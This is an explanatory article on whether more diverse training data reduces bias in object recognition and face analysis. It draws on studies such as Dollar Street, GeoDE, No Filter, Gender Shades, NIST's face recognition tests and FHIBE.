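Object recognition is the task of naming what a photograph shows. If diverse data can remove bias from any task, it ought to work for this one, because the label "soap" does not repeat an unfair decision, as "rejected" can in a hiring file. Diverse data here means photographs from more countries and from both poor and rich homes. Researchers have tried to supply it with tens of thousands of commissioned photographs and with 100 billion pictures from the web.

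### Where the pictures came from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced the origins of images in two widely used public training collections. ImageNet had 14 million images in its 2011 release, and Open Images had about 9 million. The researchers could identify the country for only some of the images, including about 2 million in Open Images. Of these images, around 45 percent in ImageNet and 32 percent in Open Images came from the United States. In both collections, about 1 percent came from China and about 2 percent from India.

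To see whether this mattered, the researchers asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own communities to match given labels. Classifiers trained on the two collections were far less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier tended to mistake them for chain mail, yet when the researchers mapped which parts of a picture had most influenced the answer, they found the face rather than the clothes. In a second test, a classifier recognised grooms from the United States and Australia with high confidence, but those from Ethiopia and Pakistan much less consistently. The real difference was probably larger, because the researchers had to find their pictures with web search and an image classifier, which are likely to miss pictures that classifiers fail to recognise.

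### Soap in Nepal and in Britain

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a model trained on public data. Dollar Street also records each family's monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. The researchers dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item" and kept 20,455 photographs in 117 categories. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and a person judged whether any of them was right.

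One photograph showed soap in a Nepalese home with a monthly income of $288. All five commercial services misidentified it as food, and Microsoft's labels included cheese, bread and cake. Another showed soap in a British home with a monthly income of $1,890. IBM's service returned "soap dispenser", while the other four mostly returned bathroom fixtures, such as a sink or a faucet, so even the better answers depended heavily on the setting.

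The six systems' average accuracy was about 10 percent lower for homes with incomes below 50 dollars a month than for those with incomes above 3,500 dollars a month. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Accuracy also rose with income among the 2,221 photographs from India, so differences between countries do not fully explain the gaps in accuracy.

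These errors have at least three causes. One is that the objects themselves look different, as the soap did. Another is that their surroundings differ. A program that has mostly seen toothbrushes beside sinks can come to rely on the sink to recognize them, which doesn't work in a home without a bathroom. Photographs from more homes should reduce errors from both causes.

The remaining cause is that the same category covers different things in different places. Indonesian and English kitchens use different spices, and an Indian wedding looks little like an American one. More pictures still help with weddings, since everyone agrees that both are weddings. Their benefit is less clear for "refrigerator", a label that Dollar Street also gives to the pots and pans in which poorer families keep things cool. A program that answers "pot" is marked wrong even though it has identified the object correctly.

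### How English selects the pictures

Developers of the older image collections usually chose photographs by searching sites such as Flickr for tags from a list of English nouns. These searches missed photographs tagged only in another language, such as a wedding tagged in Hindi, and objects with no English name had no category. When DeVries and colleagues ran the same searches in English and Hindi, the two sets of pictures were visibly different.

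Newer models learn from pictures and the captions that accompany them on the web. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP both work this way. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, x, and another turns a caption into a list of the same length, y. Training makes the product x·y large when picture and caption belong together and small when they do not. In SigLIP, the penalty for each combination of picture and caption is

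log(1 + exp(−z(t·(x·y) − b)))

where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are numbers that the model also learns. To classify a photograph, a user writes the name of each category as a caption and picks the one whose numbers fit the picture best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the categories.

A model trained on captioned images doesn't need a list of nouns to learn from, but its developers still choose the captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of CLIP, SigLIP and several other influential models kept only pairs with English captions. Discarding a caption also discards its image, so this filter removes many photographs of kitchens from places where people write in other languages.

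A filter can have much the same effect without any rule about language. Developers often use an existing model to score how well each caption fits its picture, then discard low-scoring pairs. A model trained mainly on English tends to give good Turkish or Japanese captions low scores. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* that English captions make up about a third of a raw web crawl but dominate the part such a filter keeps.

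### Commissioning photographs by region

The most direct remedy is to pay people to take the missing pictures. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) had more than 4,500 people photograph 40 kinds of object, such as cleaning equipment and buses, in Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. They collected 61,940 images, spread roughly evenly over regions and objects. The images cost $1.08 each, about $67,000 in all, not counting the researchers' time.

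CLIP showed a familiar regional gap when tested on the collection, correctly naming 85.8 percent of the European objects and 78.7 percent of the African ones. The gap was much wider for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88 percent of fences in Europe but 60 percent in Africa, and 95 percent of stoves in the Americas but 67 percent in East Asia.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then used part of the collection for training. They kept the training set at 38,353 pictures and replaced 29,820 ImageNet pictures with their own. Accuracy rose from 62.7 to 86.7 percent on African photographs and from 69.9 to 90.0 percent on European ones, so the gap between the two regions fell from 7.2 points to 3.3.

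Europe gained 20 points even though ImageNet already had plenty of European pictures, so much of the improvement must have come from the way people took the new photographs, with good light and a single object filling at least a quarter of the frame, exactly as in the test. The researchers recognised this problem and also tested the model on Dollar Street, where average accuracy on 13 shared categories rose from 60 to 69 percent. Light fixtures improved from 36 to 63 percent, though stoves fell from 89 to 85 and dustbins from 76 to 68. When the researchers added pictures from one region at a time, accuracy rose in Europe too, but it rose more in the region that had supplied the pictures, and it was still rising when the pictures ran out. This is fairly good evidence that where pictures are taken matters in itself.

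### Keeping the captions that are not in English

Commissioned photographs are too expensive for models that learn from billions of pictures. Pouget and colleagues tested a cheaper option, which is to keep more of the data already on the web. They trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, using three versions of the data: image-caption pairs with English captions only, pairs from the whole world in their original languages, and the same worldwide pairs with captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version to check that the differences were not due to chance.

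| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| COCO, matching a caption to a picture | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |

The small average gain on Dollar Street hides a larger change between groups. With English captions only, the model recognised 29.9 percent of objects in homes with up to 200 dollars a month and 62.4 percent in homes with more than 1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for photographs from Africa and South America and fell for those from Europe and North America. (These gaps are wider than the one DeVries and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Here a model had to choose from a fixed list of ImageNet categories,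 with no human judge to accept a near miss.)

Training on captions from around the world in their original languages brought accuracy on Dollar Street to only 48.8 percent. The test names its categories in English, so learning about an object under its Hindi name does little to raise a model's score.

The last two rows of the table show that training on worldwide data lowered scores on ImageNet and COCO. Developers have usually compared models on these two tests, which consist mostly of Western pictures, so a team that used only them would conclude that the English filter was an improvement. Pouget and colleagues found that they could avoid the loss by training on worldwide data first and English data afterwards. With half the training on each, a model scored 70.7 percent on ImageNet and 45.3 percent on landmarks, slightly better than the English-only model on both, but it lost most of the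 gain on landmarks that came from training only on worldwide data.

Nguyen and colleagues found no conflict between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy in the worst-scoring GeoDE region. They translated the captions of 128 million image-caption pairs into English before filtering the pairs for quality, so that the filter no longer marked down good captions because of their language. They trained one model on the pairs that passed with their original captions, and another on those pairs plus the ones that passed after translation. Adding the translated pairs raised accuracy from 31.6 to 33.6 percent on ImageNet and from 68.8 to 72.5 percent in the worst GeoDE region. Both scores fell when they kept the pictures chosen by the ordinary filter and only translated the captions, so the benefit came from pictures that the ordinary filter had discarded.

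A likely reason one team saw a loss on ImageNet and the other a gain is the size of their data pools. Good English image-text pairs are scarce in a pool of 128 million, so the model can benefit from non-English ones. A pool of billions has plenty of good English pairs, and each non-English pair replaces one that resembles the ImageNet test.

### A hundred billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data rather than the mix. They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times the largest collection previously reported, without filtering for language or quality. They also drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model saw 100 billion examples during training, so a model trained on the 1 billion sample went through it 100 times.

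Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs barely improved results on the Western tests. The largest model's error on ImageNet fell from 25.6 to 24.9 percent. Its accuracy at identifying the country of a Dollar Street photograph, after seeing ten examples per country, improved much more, from 40.9 to 46.3 percent. It also became clearly better at finding the picture that a caption describes in Telugu, an Indian language that accounts for less than 0.04 percent of the data.

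Naming the objects in poor homes was another matter. The largest model's accuracy on Dollar Street was as follows.

| Monthly household income | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 | 32.3% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| $200 to $685 | 44.9% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| $685 to $1,998 | 58.4% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| Over $1,998 | 64.5% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| Gap between top and bottom, in points | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

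The income gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the smallest model but hardly moved for the two larger ones, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that scale reduces disparity holds only for the smallest. They also fitted a curve to each model's progress during training to estimate the error it would approach if training never ended. For the largest model on Dollar Street, that estimate was about 44 percent with each of the three collections, even though the largest collection had a hundred times as many pictures as the smallest.

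The likely explanation is that a random 1 percent of the web contains the same mix of homes as the whole. Dollar Street includes families with no internet access, who upload few pictures of their homes. Pouget and colleagues narrowed the income gap by 5 points by changing the mix, whereas using a hundred times as much data did not narrow it for the largest model here. *DataComp* (2023), a study of how to select web data for training, also supports this explanation. Its models had a smaller gap between groups on Dollar Street than an ImageNet model did, but they did worse than a model trained further on Dollar Street's own photographs.

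In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues also changed the data mix. They repeated examples in seven rare languages, which together made up 0.8 percent of the data, until each language made up 1 percent. Results improved considerably in those languages and got slightly worse in the common ones.

On GeoDE, by contrast, regional differences have almost disappeared. The largest model trained on 100 billion pairs recognised 93.6 percent of African objects and 96.3 percent of European ones. This 2.7-point gap between regions is compatible with the 32-point gap between incomes on Dollar Street, because the two collections show different homes. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024), which used both as tests, notes that GeoDE's contributors sent in their own pictures under fixed rules, while Dollar Street's photographers deliberately visited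 disadvantaged and isolated areas. A paid contributor with a smartphone in Lagos adds geographical diversity, but may own household objects much like those of someone in Madrid.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have not closed the income gap. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well image models perform on unfamiliar pictures, compared models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs from homes with monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841. The models it ranked as better were more accurate for every income group, but the improvement was larger for richer homes. The sample leaves out the poorest families, for whom earlier models did worst.

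Large assistants that handle both text and pictures have a related weakness. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared what models know about cultural objects when a question names the object with what they know when it only shows a picture. Scores on encyclopedic questions dropped by between 8 and 28 points when the picture replaced the name, with large differences between regions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was strong overall and had the largest drop. A model may therefore have read a great deal about an object and still not know it when it sees it, which more text alone is unlikely to cure. (The United States was also the easiest country and Mexico the hardest in *ValueGround* (2026), a test of matching pictures to the answers people give in surveys about values.)

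Some recent models are also still trained on data selected for English. *Clipstral* (2026) compared current models on matching pictures and captions in 36 languages. One recent model, TIPSv2-g, found the right match 58.0 percent of the time in English and 3.9 percent on average in the other languages. The Clipstral model scored 57.8 percent in English and 59.7 percent in the others, so a model can do well in other languages without losing much accuracy in English. However, the comparison tests how well models handle the language of the caption more than how well they recognize objects from different places. Pouget and colleagues judged that tourists had probably taken most of the test's pictures from non-Western countries. Their models trained on English-only and worldwide data did about equally well on the test when the captions were in English.

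### One word, several objects

More diverse data works comparatively well for household objects because a resident of Jakarta can photograph a kind of dustbin missing from older collections and name it correctly. Another thousand pictures can fix a model's errors when an object's shape or the room around it is unfamiliar, provided someone takes them in homes that aren't shown on the web.

More diverse photographs help less when the label doesn't fit the object. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared each label in Dollar Street with the object pictured. It estimated, using language models and some manual correction, that the two did not match in 38 percent of cases on average. The label "refrigerator" covered clay pots and cooler boxes, and "toothpaste" covered charcoal in a Malawian home living on 84 dollars a month. Part of the measured performance gap between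 income groups therefore comes from the test, which marks a model wrong if it doesn't label charcoal as toothpaste.

Nwatu and colleagues replaced the names of objects with descriptions of what they are for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", which fits a bed, a Nepali charpai and a straw mat. This reduced the gap in CLIP's performance between rich and poor homes by a median of 6 points, without new photographs or retraining. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) similarly added country-specific descriptions, such as thatch for roofs in Myanmar and a squatting design for toilets in Nepal. CLIP could use these descriptions, so it had already learned something about such objects that the English word alone did not bring out.

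Describing objects by their use can leave out details people need. A blind person who asks a phone what is on the shelf wants to know whether it is a toothbrush or a chewing stick, and "object for cleaning teeth" doesn't tell them which. Answering requires more specific names, which standard category lists often lack. Nwatu and colleagues searched the category lists of well-known collections for 100 of the rarest objects in their atlas, such as the calabash. Open Images, with almost 20,000 categories, had 61 of them, ImageNet had 8, and GeoDE had none.

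GeoDE at first received too few pictures of stoves, so it clarified the word to mean "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". More pictures then arrived, but a family in Togo that cooks over charcoal, as one in Dollar Street does, has no stove by that definition, and hiring more photographers there would not change that.

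## Face analysis before and after more diverse data

Face analysis software infers things such as a person's age, sex or identity from a picture of their face. Unlike the work on household photographs, this field has a public test of commercial products from before and after their makers tried to close a known gap. Researchers tested three products in the spring of 2017 and again, on the same portraits, in August 2018. The gap between the groups with the best and worst results fell by about nine-tenths in two products and by half in the third. It is harder to tell how much of the fall came from more diverse data, meaning pictures of people with more skin types, of both sexes and from more countries.

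### Guessing sex from 1,270 portraits

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, came to study face analysis by accident while building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. Its face-tracking software worked so unreliably on darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned colleague had to demonstrate the installation. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, she then tried commercial programs on photographs of herself. Some found no face, and those that did consistently got her sex wrong.

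The usual test sets contained too few people like her to show how common this was. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 79.6 percent of the people in one US government test set had lighter skin, even though its makers wanted it to be geographically diverse. In Adience, a common test for sex classification, the share was 86.2 percent.

"Gender Shades" built a new test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and most members have either quite dark or quite light skin. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the study grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Each of the four combinations of sex and skin group made up between 21 and 30 percent of the portraits.

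The researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft and IBM and through the Chinese service Face++. All three returned only "male" or "female", and whether those two labels can be right for everybody is a separate question. The products misclassified the following shares of each group.

| Product, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
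| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set and accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the products were wrong almost 47 percent of the time, nearly the error rate of random guessing. Testing by sex alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++, for example, was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

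Differences between the countries' photographs could not fully explain the gap in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits had consistent lighting and included many people with darker skin and many with lighter skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women there and made no mistakes on men or lighter women.

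None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the audit could not determine whether a shortage of examples caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might correlate with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested whether skin tone or hair explained the gap by altering the skin tone in photographs and cropping out the hair, and neither accounted for it. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) likewise cites work by Muthukumar that found skin type itself had a minimal effect. If face shape or makeup is responsible, more pictures of darker-skinned women should help.

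### The same portraits in 2018

All three companies released new versions within seven months of learning of the results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
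| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 points |

Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error did not rise for any group, even lighter men, whom the old versions had almost always classified correctly. Because the portraits had not changed, the result also rules out a pessimistic explanation of the first audit, that the pictures of darker women lacked the detail a program would need.

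The companies had changed their models as well as their data. Microsoft announced that it had expanded and revised its training and test sets, begun collecting new pictures with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier. At IBM, the chief architect of the Watson system told MIT Media Lab that the new model had half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. Nobody outside the companies could separate the effects of the two changes by training the old network on the new pictures, or the new network on the old ones.

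The audit can't show how much of the improvement came from more diverse data. Darker women's error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points and lighter men's by at most 0.3, as one would expect if the companies had added pictures of darker women. But the systems made almost no errors on lighter men to begin with, so a better network could have produced a similar pattern without new pictures. More diverse data probably accounts for much of the improvement, given how much both companies said about it.

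The new error rates also depend on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers in which the program was more than 99 percent confident, while the auditors counted every answer. The auditors also raised the possibility that companies had tuned their products to this kind of portrait. The auditors had not given anyone the test set, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild it.

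Later work gives reason to be cautious about how far the repair went. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) used a different collection of photographs to test products from Amazon and Microsoft and a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves. All three were least accurate for African American women. Equal numbers of training images do not guarantee equal accuracy. According to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021), the Pew Research Center trained a series of models on as many pictures of women as of men, and each was at least somewhat better at recognising one sex than the other.

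### Matching a face to an identity

Many news stories took *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. A sex classifier gives a single picture one of two fixed labels, male or female. A face recogniser turns each of two pictures into a list of numbers and computes a score for how similar the lists are. If the score reaches the operator's threshold, the system reports that the pictures show the same person. Usually, neither person appeared in its training data.

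A recogniser can therefore fail in two ways. A false match occurs when pictures of two people score above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. When someone unlocks a phone, a false non-match is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

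Errors in gender classification do not simply carry over to face recognition. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* found that pictures in which a classifier got the person's sex wrong were less likely than others to produce a false match with somebody else. People whose sex the classifier got right in some pictures and wrong in others were more likely to have a false non-match. The 2018 fixes to the three products are therefore little evidence about whether their makers' face recognition systems improved.

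The largest test of face recognition came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that evaluates algorithms submitted by their developers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police mugshots.

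The rate of false matches often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of false non-matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On good application photographs, false matches were most frequent among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least frequent among Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as frequent among women as among men, and more frequent among children and old people than among middle-aged people.

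Photo quality mattered mainly for false non-matches. In mugshots, which police take with standard equipment and lighting, black people had the lowest rate of false non-matches. In hurried pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better cameras and lighting could reduce that gap without any change to the training data, but the gap in false matches appeared even in good portraits.

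### Why a small difference in scores becomes a large one

A modest difference in how an algorithm scores two groups can make their false match rates differ by a factor of 100. Suppose that similarity scores for pairs of different people in group A follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the operator counts any score above 4 as a match. About 3 in 100,000 comparisons will give a false match. If the algorithm scores faces in group B as slightly more alike, with an average of 0.5, about 23 in 100,000 comparisons will give a false match, seven times as many. With an average of 1, about 135 in 100,000 will, or 43 times as many.

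Raising the threshold to 5 would give the last of these groups the same low rate of false matches that group A had at 4, but the system would also miss more true matches. If two pictures of the same person score 7 on average, with the same spread, the share missed rises from about 0.1 percent to 2.3 percent. Operators nearly always use one threshold for everybody, so Grother and colleagues insist that testers report both kinds of error at a fixed threshold. Adjusting the threshold until each group has the same rate of false matches hides the larger of the two gaps.

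Searching a database magnifies the difference. If an algorithm compares one face with N others and the chance of a false match is p each time, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the database holds 10,000 photographs of people from the searched person's own group, this chance is 27 percent for group A and 90 percent for the group whose scores average 0.5. Some search algorithms avoid this by using the whole database to adjust their scores. NIST could not detect a difference in false matches between groups for several of these, including ones from Idemia and NEC, and the fairest search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

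### Algorithms developed in China

The best evidence in NIST's tests that training data matter came from algorithms developed in China. Most algorithms gave many false matches for East Asian faces, but some of the Chinese ones gave few, sometimes fewer than for white faces. In NIST's announcement, Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, called such results an "encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", provided that developers could use such data.

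The results are encouraging, but they do not come from an experiment. NIST did not train the algorithms, see what their developers had trained them on, or study causes, so a developer's location is only a stand-in for the faces in its training set. A Chinese developer with many Chinese faces does not necessarily have diverse data, since it may only have a different majority. The results support the narrower claim that an algorithm learns to tell apart the kinds of faces it has seen most. That is enough reason to try adding more pictures of a neglected group.

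NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables dated 5 March 2025, now states more directly that false matches can become more frequent for a group under-represented in the training images, even when the photographs are good. It attributes differences in false non-matches largely to photography, such as too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. For each algorithm, NIST now sets a threshold that allows 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall, then publishes the best and worst rates across combinations of five regions, five age groups and two sexes, so a buyer can look up how much a product's rates differ between groups.

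### A British police search

British figures from December 2025 show that the gap can still be large in a system police use. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software police use to search photographs in the Police National Database. At one of the settings, a search for someone not in the database wrongly returned a candidate 0.04 percent of the time if that person was white, 4.0 percent if Asian and 5.5 percent if black. Among black people, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women.

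The police could have removed much of the disparity in the old system by keeping a higher match threshold. According to the Guardian, police leaders learned of the problem in 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which showed no significant difference between groups in the laboratory's tests. More diverse training data may well be one reason for that result.

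Many American police searches use no threshold at all. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, for every search, and an officer decides whether one of them is the suspect. The algorithm's rate of false matches is then no longer the relevant figure, because the result depends on whether the officer can tell similar strangers apart and looks for other evidence. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented her arrest, but so would checking the surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

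### Experiments with balanced training data

For *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer drew seven subsets with different proportions of men and women from each of two large collections of faces. They trained a recognition network on every subset with three training objectives, producing 42 models. Training on equal numbers of men and women still left a gap in accuracy between them, and the gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women. The mix with the smallest gap did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average.

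Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied between African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). A model trained only on African faces had more even accuracy across the four groups than one trained on equal numbers of each. Mixes with a larger share of African faces also gave more even accuracy than the balanced mix.

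A more recent experiment supports balancing the data, though on another task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Talking-Bench*, studied programs that detect deepfakes, here videos in which software has made a still portrait appear to talk. They trained four detectors on a balanced set and on an imbalanced one, each with 2,371 real and 2,372 fake videos, and tested them all on the same balanced videos. The table shows the share of fakes each detector caught when false alarms were limited to one real video in a thousand. It also gives a measure of how unevenly false alarms fell on different groups, for which lower is better.

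| Detector | Fakes caught, imbalanced training | Fakes caught, balanced training | Unevenness, imbalanced training | Unevenness, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 87.9% | 98.5% | 51.1 | 41.1 |
| FTCN | 29.4% | 37.0% | 77.2 | 63.6 |
| TALL | 68.0% | 90.0% | 49.4 | 27.3 |
| Adapter | 79.9% | 97.8% | 29.8 | 14.3 |

The two training sets were the same size, so the gains came from the mix. But much of the unevenness remained, and another measure, the gap in overall accuracy between groups, grew slightly for Xception and FTCN. The test set had only about 300 real videos, or about six for each of its 48 combinations of race, sex and age, so a few mistakes can change these figures a lot.

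Balancing also did not fix a fault unrelated to race, sex or age. In the main test, the real and fake videos showed different people. When Wu and colleagues tested the same four detectors on real and fake videos of the same people, none did much better than chance, and some did worse. Xception's AUC fell from 99.98 percent to 46 percent on one set of these videos; guessing would score 50 percent. The detectors had probably learned to recognise the people who appeared in fakes rather than the traces that the software leaves.

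### Why balance helps in one experiment and not in another

One reason is that equal numbers produce equal errors only if the groups are equally hard to learn. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, a group's error falls roughly as σ²·n^(−p), ignoring the error floor and whatever the model learns from other groups. If one group's σ² is 1.5 times another's and p is 0.5, the harder group needs 1.5^(1/0.5), or 2.25, times as many examples to reach the same error. This could explain why Gwilliam and colleagues got the most even results by skewing the training data towards African faces. It isn't a reason to drop all other faces, because a model can perform equally across groups and still be mediocre for all of them.

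Hair seems to explain part of the gap between men and women. In *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are* (2020), Albiero and Bowyer observed that women's hair covers more of the face in many photographs. When they compared only pictures with equal amounts of visible face, women's higher rate of false non-matches disappeared and even reversed. Adding pictures of women to the training set would not reveal a forehead hidden by hair in the picture the system has to judge, so this part of the error is noise in the sense used earlier. They also found that pictures of two different women tend to be more alike than pictures of two different men, which may account for women's extra false matches.

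The tasks also differ in how much of what a model learns from one group applies to another. A recogniser has to tell people within a group apart by the small differences that vary in that group. A deepfake detector looks for traces of editing, which should be much the same on every face, so its main risk is misclassifying unfamiliar kinds of faces as edited. It seems plausible that a modest number of examples from each group would prevent this, and that recognition needs many more. No experiment has yet varied the mix of groups in the training data for both tasks using the same faces and network, so this remains a guess.

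### What it costs to collect faces

Unlike a photograph of a stove, a photograph of a face can identify a person by something they can't change. This difference caused problems for IBM when it tried to supply the diversity that the 2018 audits had shown to be missing. In January 2019, it released Diversity in Faces, which VentureBeat described as a dataset of over 1 million annotations intended to reduce bias in face recognition. It contained about a million pictures, with measurements of the faces and estimates of skin colour, age and sex.

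The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences that allow reuse. Many had posted them years earlier, before anyone could have expected this use, and the pictures were often of other people, who had not granted the licence themselves. NBC News reported in March 2019 that IBM had not told the people in the pictures, and that removing a picture was difficult in practice. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect measurements of a face, and residents of the state sued. This kind of collection most burdens the groups it is meant to help, because developers lack pictures of their faces.

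Sony took the opposite approach with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All of them agreed to the use of their pictures, were paid, and can withdraw later. They also described their own pronouns, ancestry and age, so no annotator had to guess these from a face.

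FHIBE revealed both familiar and less familiar biases in existing models. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her". The researchers traced part of this to the greater variety of those people's hairstyles, which is consistent with Albiero and Bowyer's findings. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes followed stereotypes about ancestry and sex when asked neutral questions about a person's job.

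But requiring consent limits a dataset's size. FHIBE has on average about 24 people per country or area, which is enough to reveal large differences between broad groups but far too few to train a face recogniser, and Sony intends it mainly for testing. Training sets for face recognition usually contain millions of pictures from the web. FHIBE therefore shows that developers can measure bias using only pictures of people who agreed to it, but not whether it is practical to remove bias the same way.

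### LeCun and Gebru, June 2020

In June 2020, a public argument about whether data explain bias began when a user showed that PULSE, a Duke University program that turns heavily pixelated faces into sharp ones, had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was tired of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

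LeCun's case is strongest as an account of how PULSE works. The program searches the faces that a second network can generate for one that looks like the blurry picture when shrunk to the same size, so it does not recover the original face. Many different faces can match a few hundred pixels, and a generator trained mostly on white faces will mostly produce white ones. Training the generator on different pictures would change the output without changing the code. NIST's results for algorithms developed in China are consistent with this. In later posts, LeCun added that features, model design, objectives and deployment can also introduce bias, and that engineers who release a product carry more responsibility for it than researchers who publish a paper.

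His own example also shows that changing the data can move the error from one group to another, since a generator trained on faces from Senegal would turn a blurry photo of a Finn into an African face. Even a generator trained on perfectly balanced data would have to invent the missing detail, and would often produce a different person's face. No training set would make PULSE safe for identifying suspects, so somebody has to decide not to use it that way.

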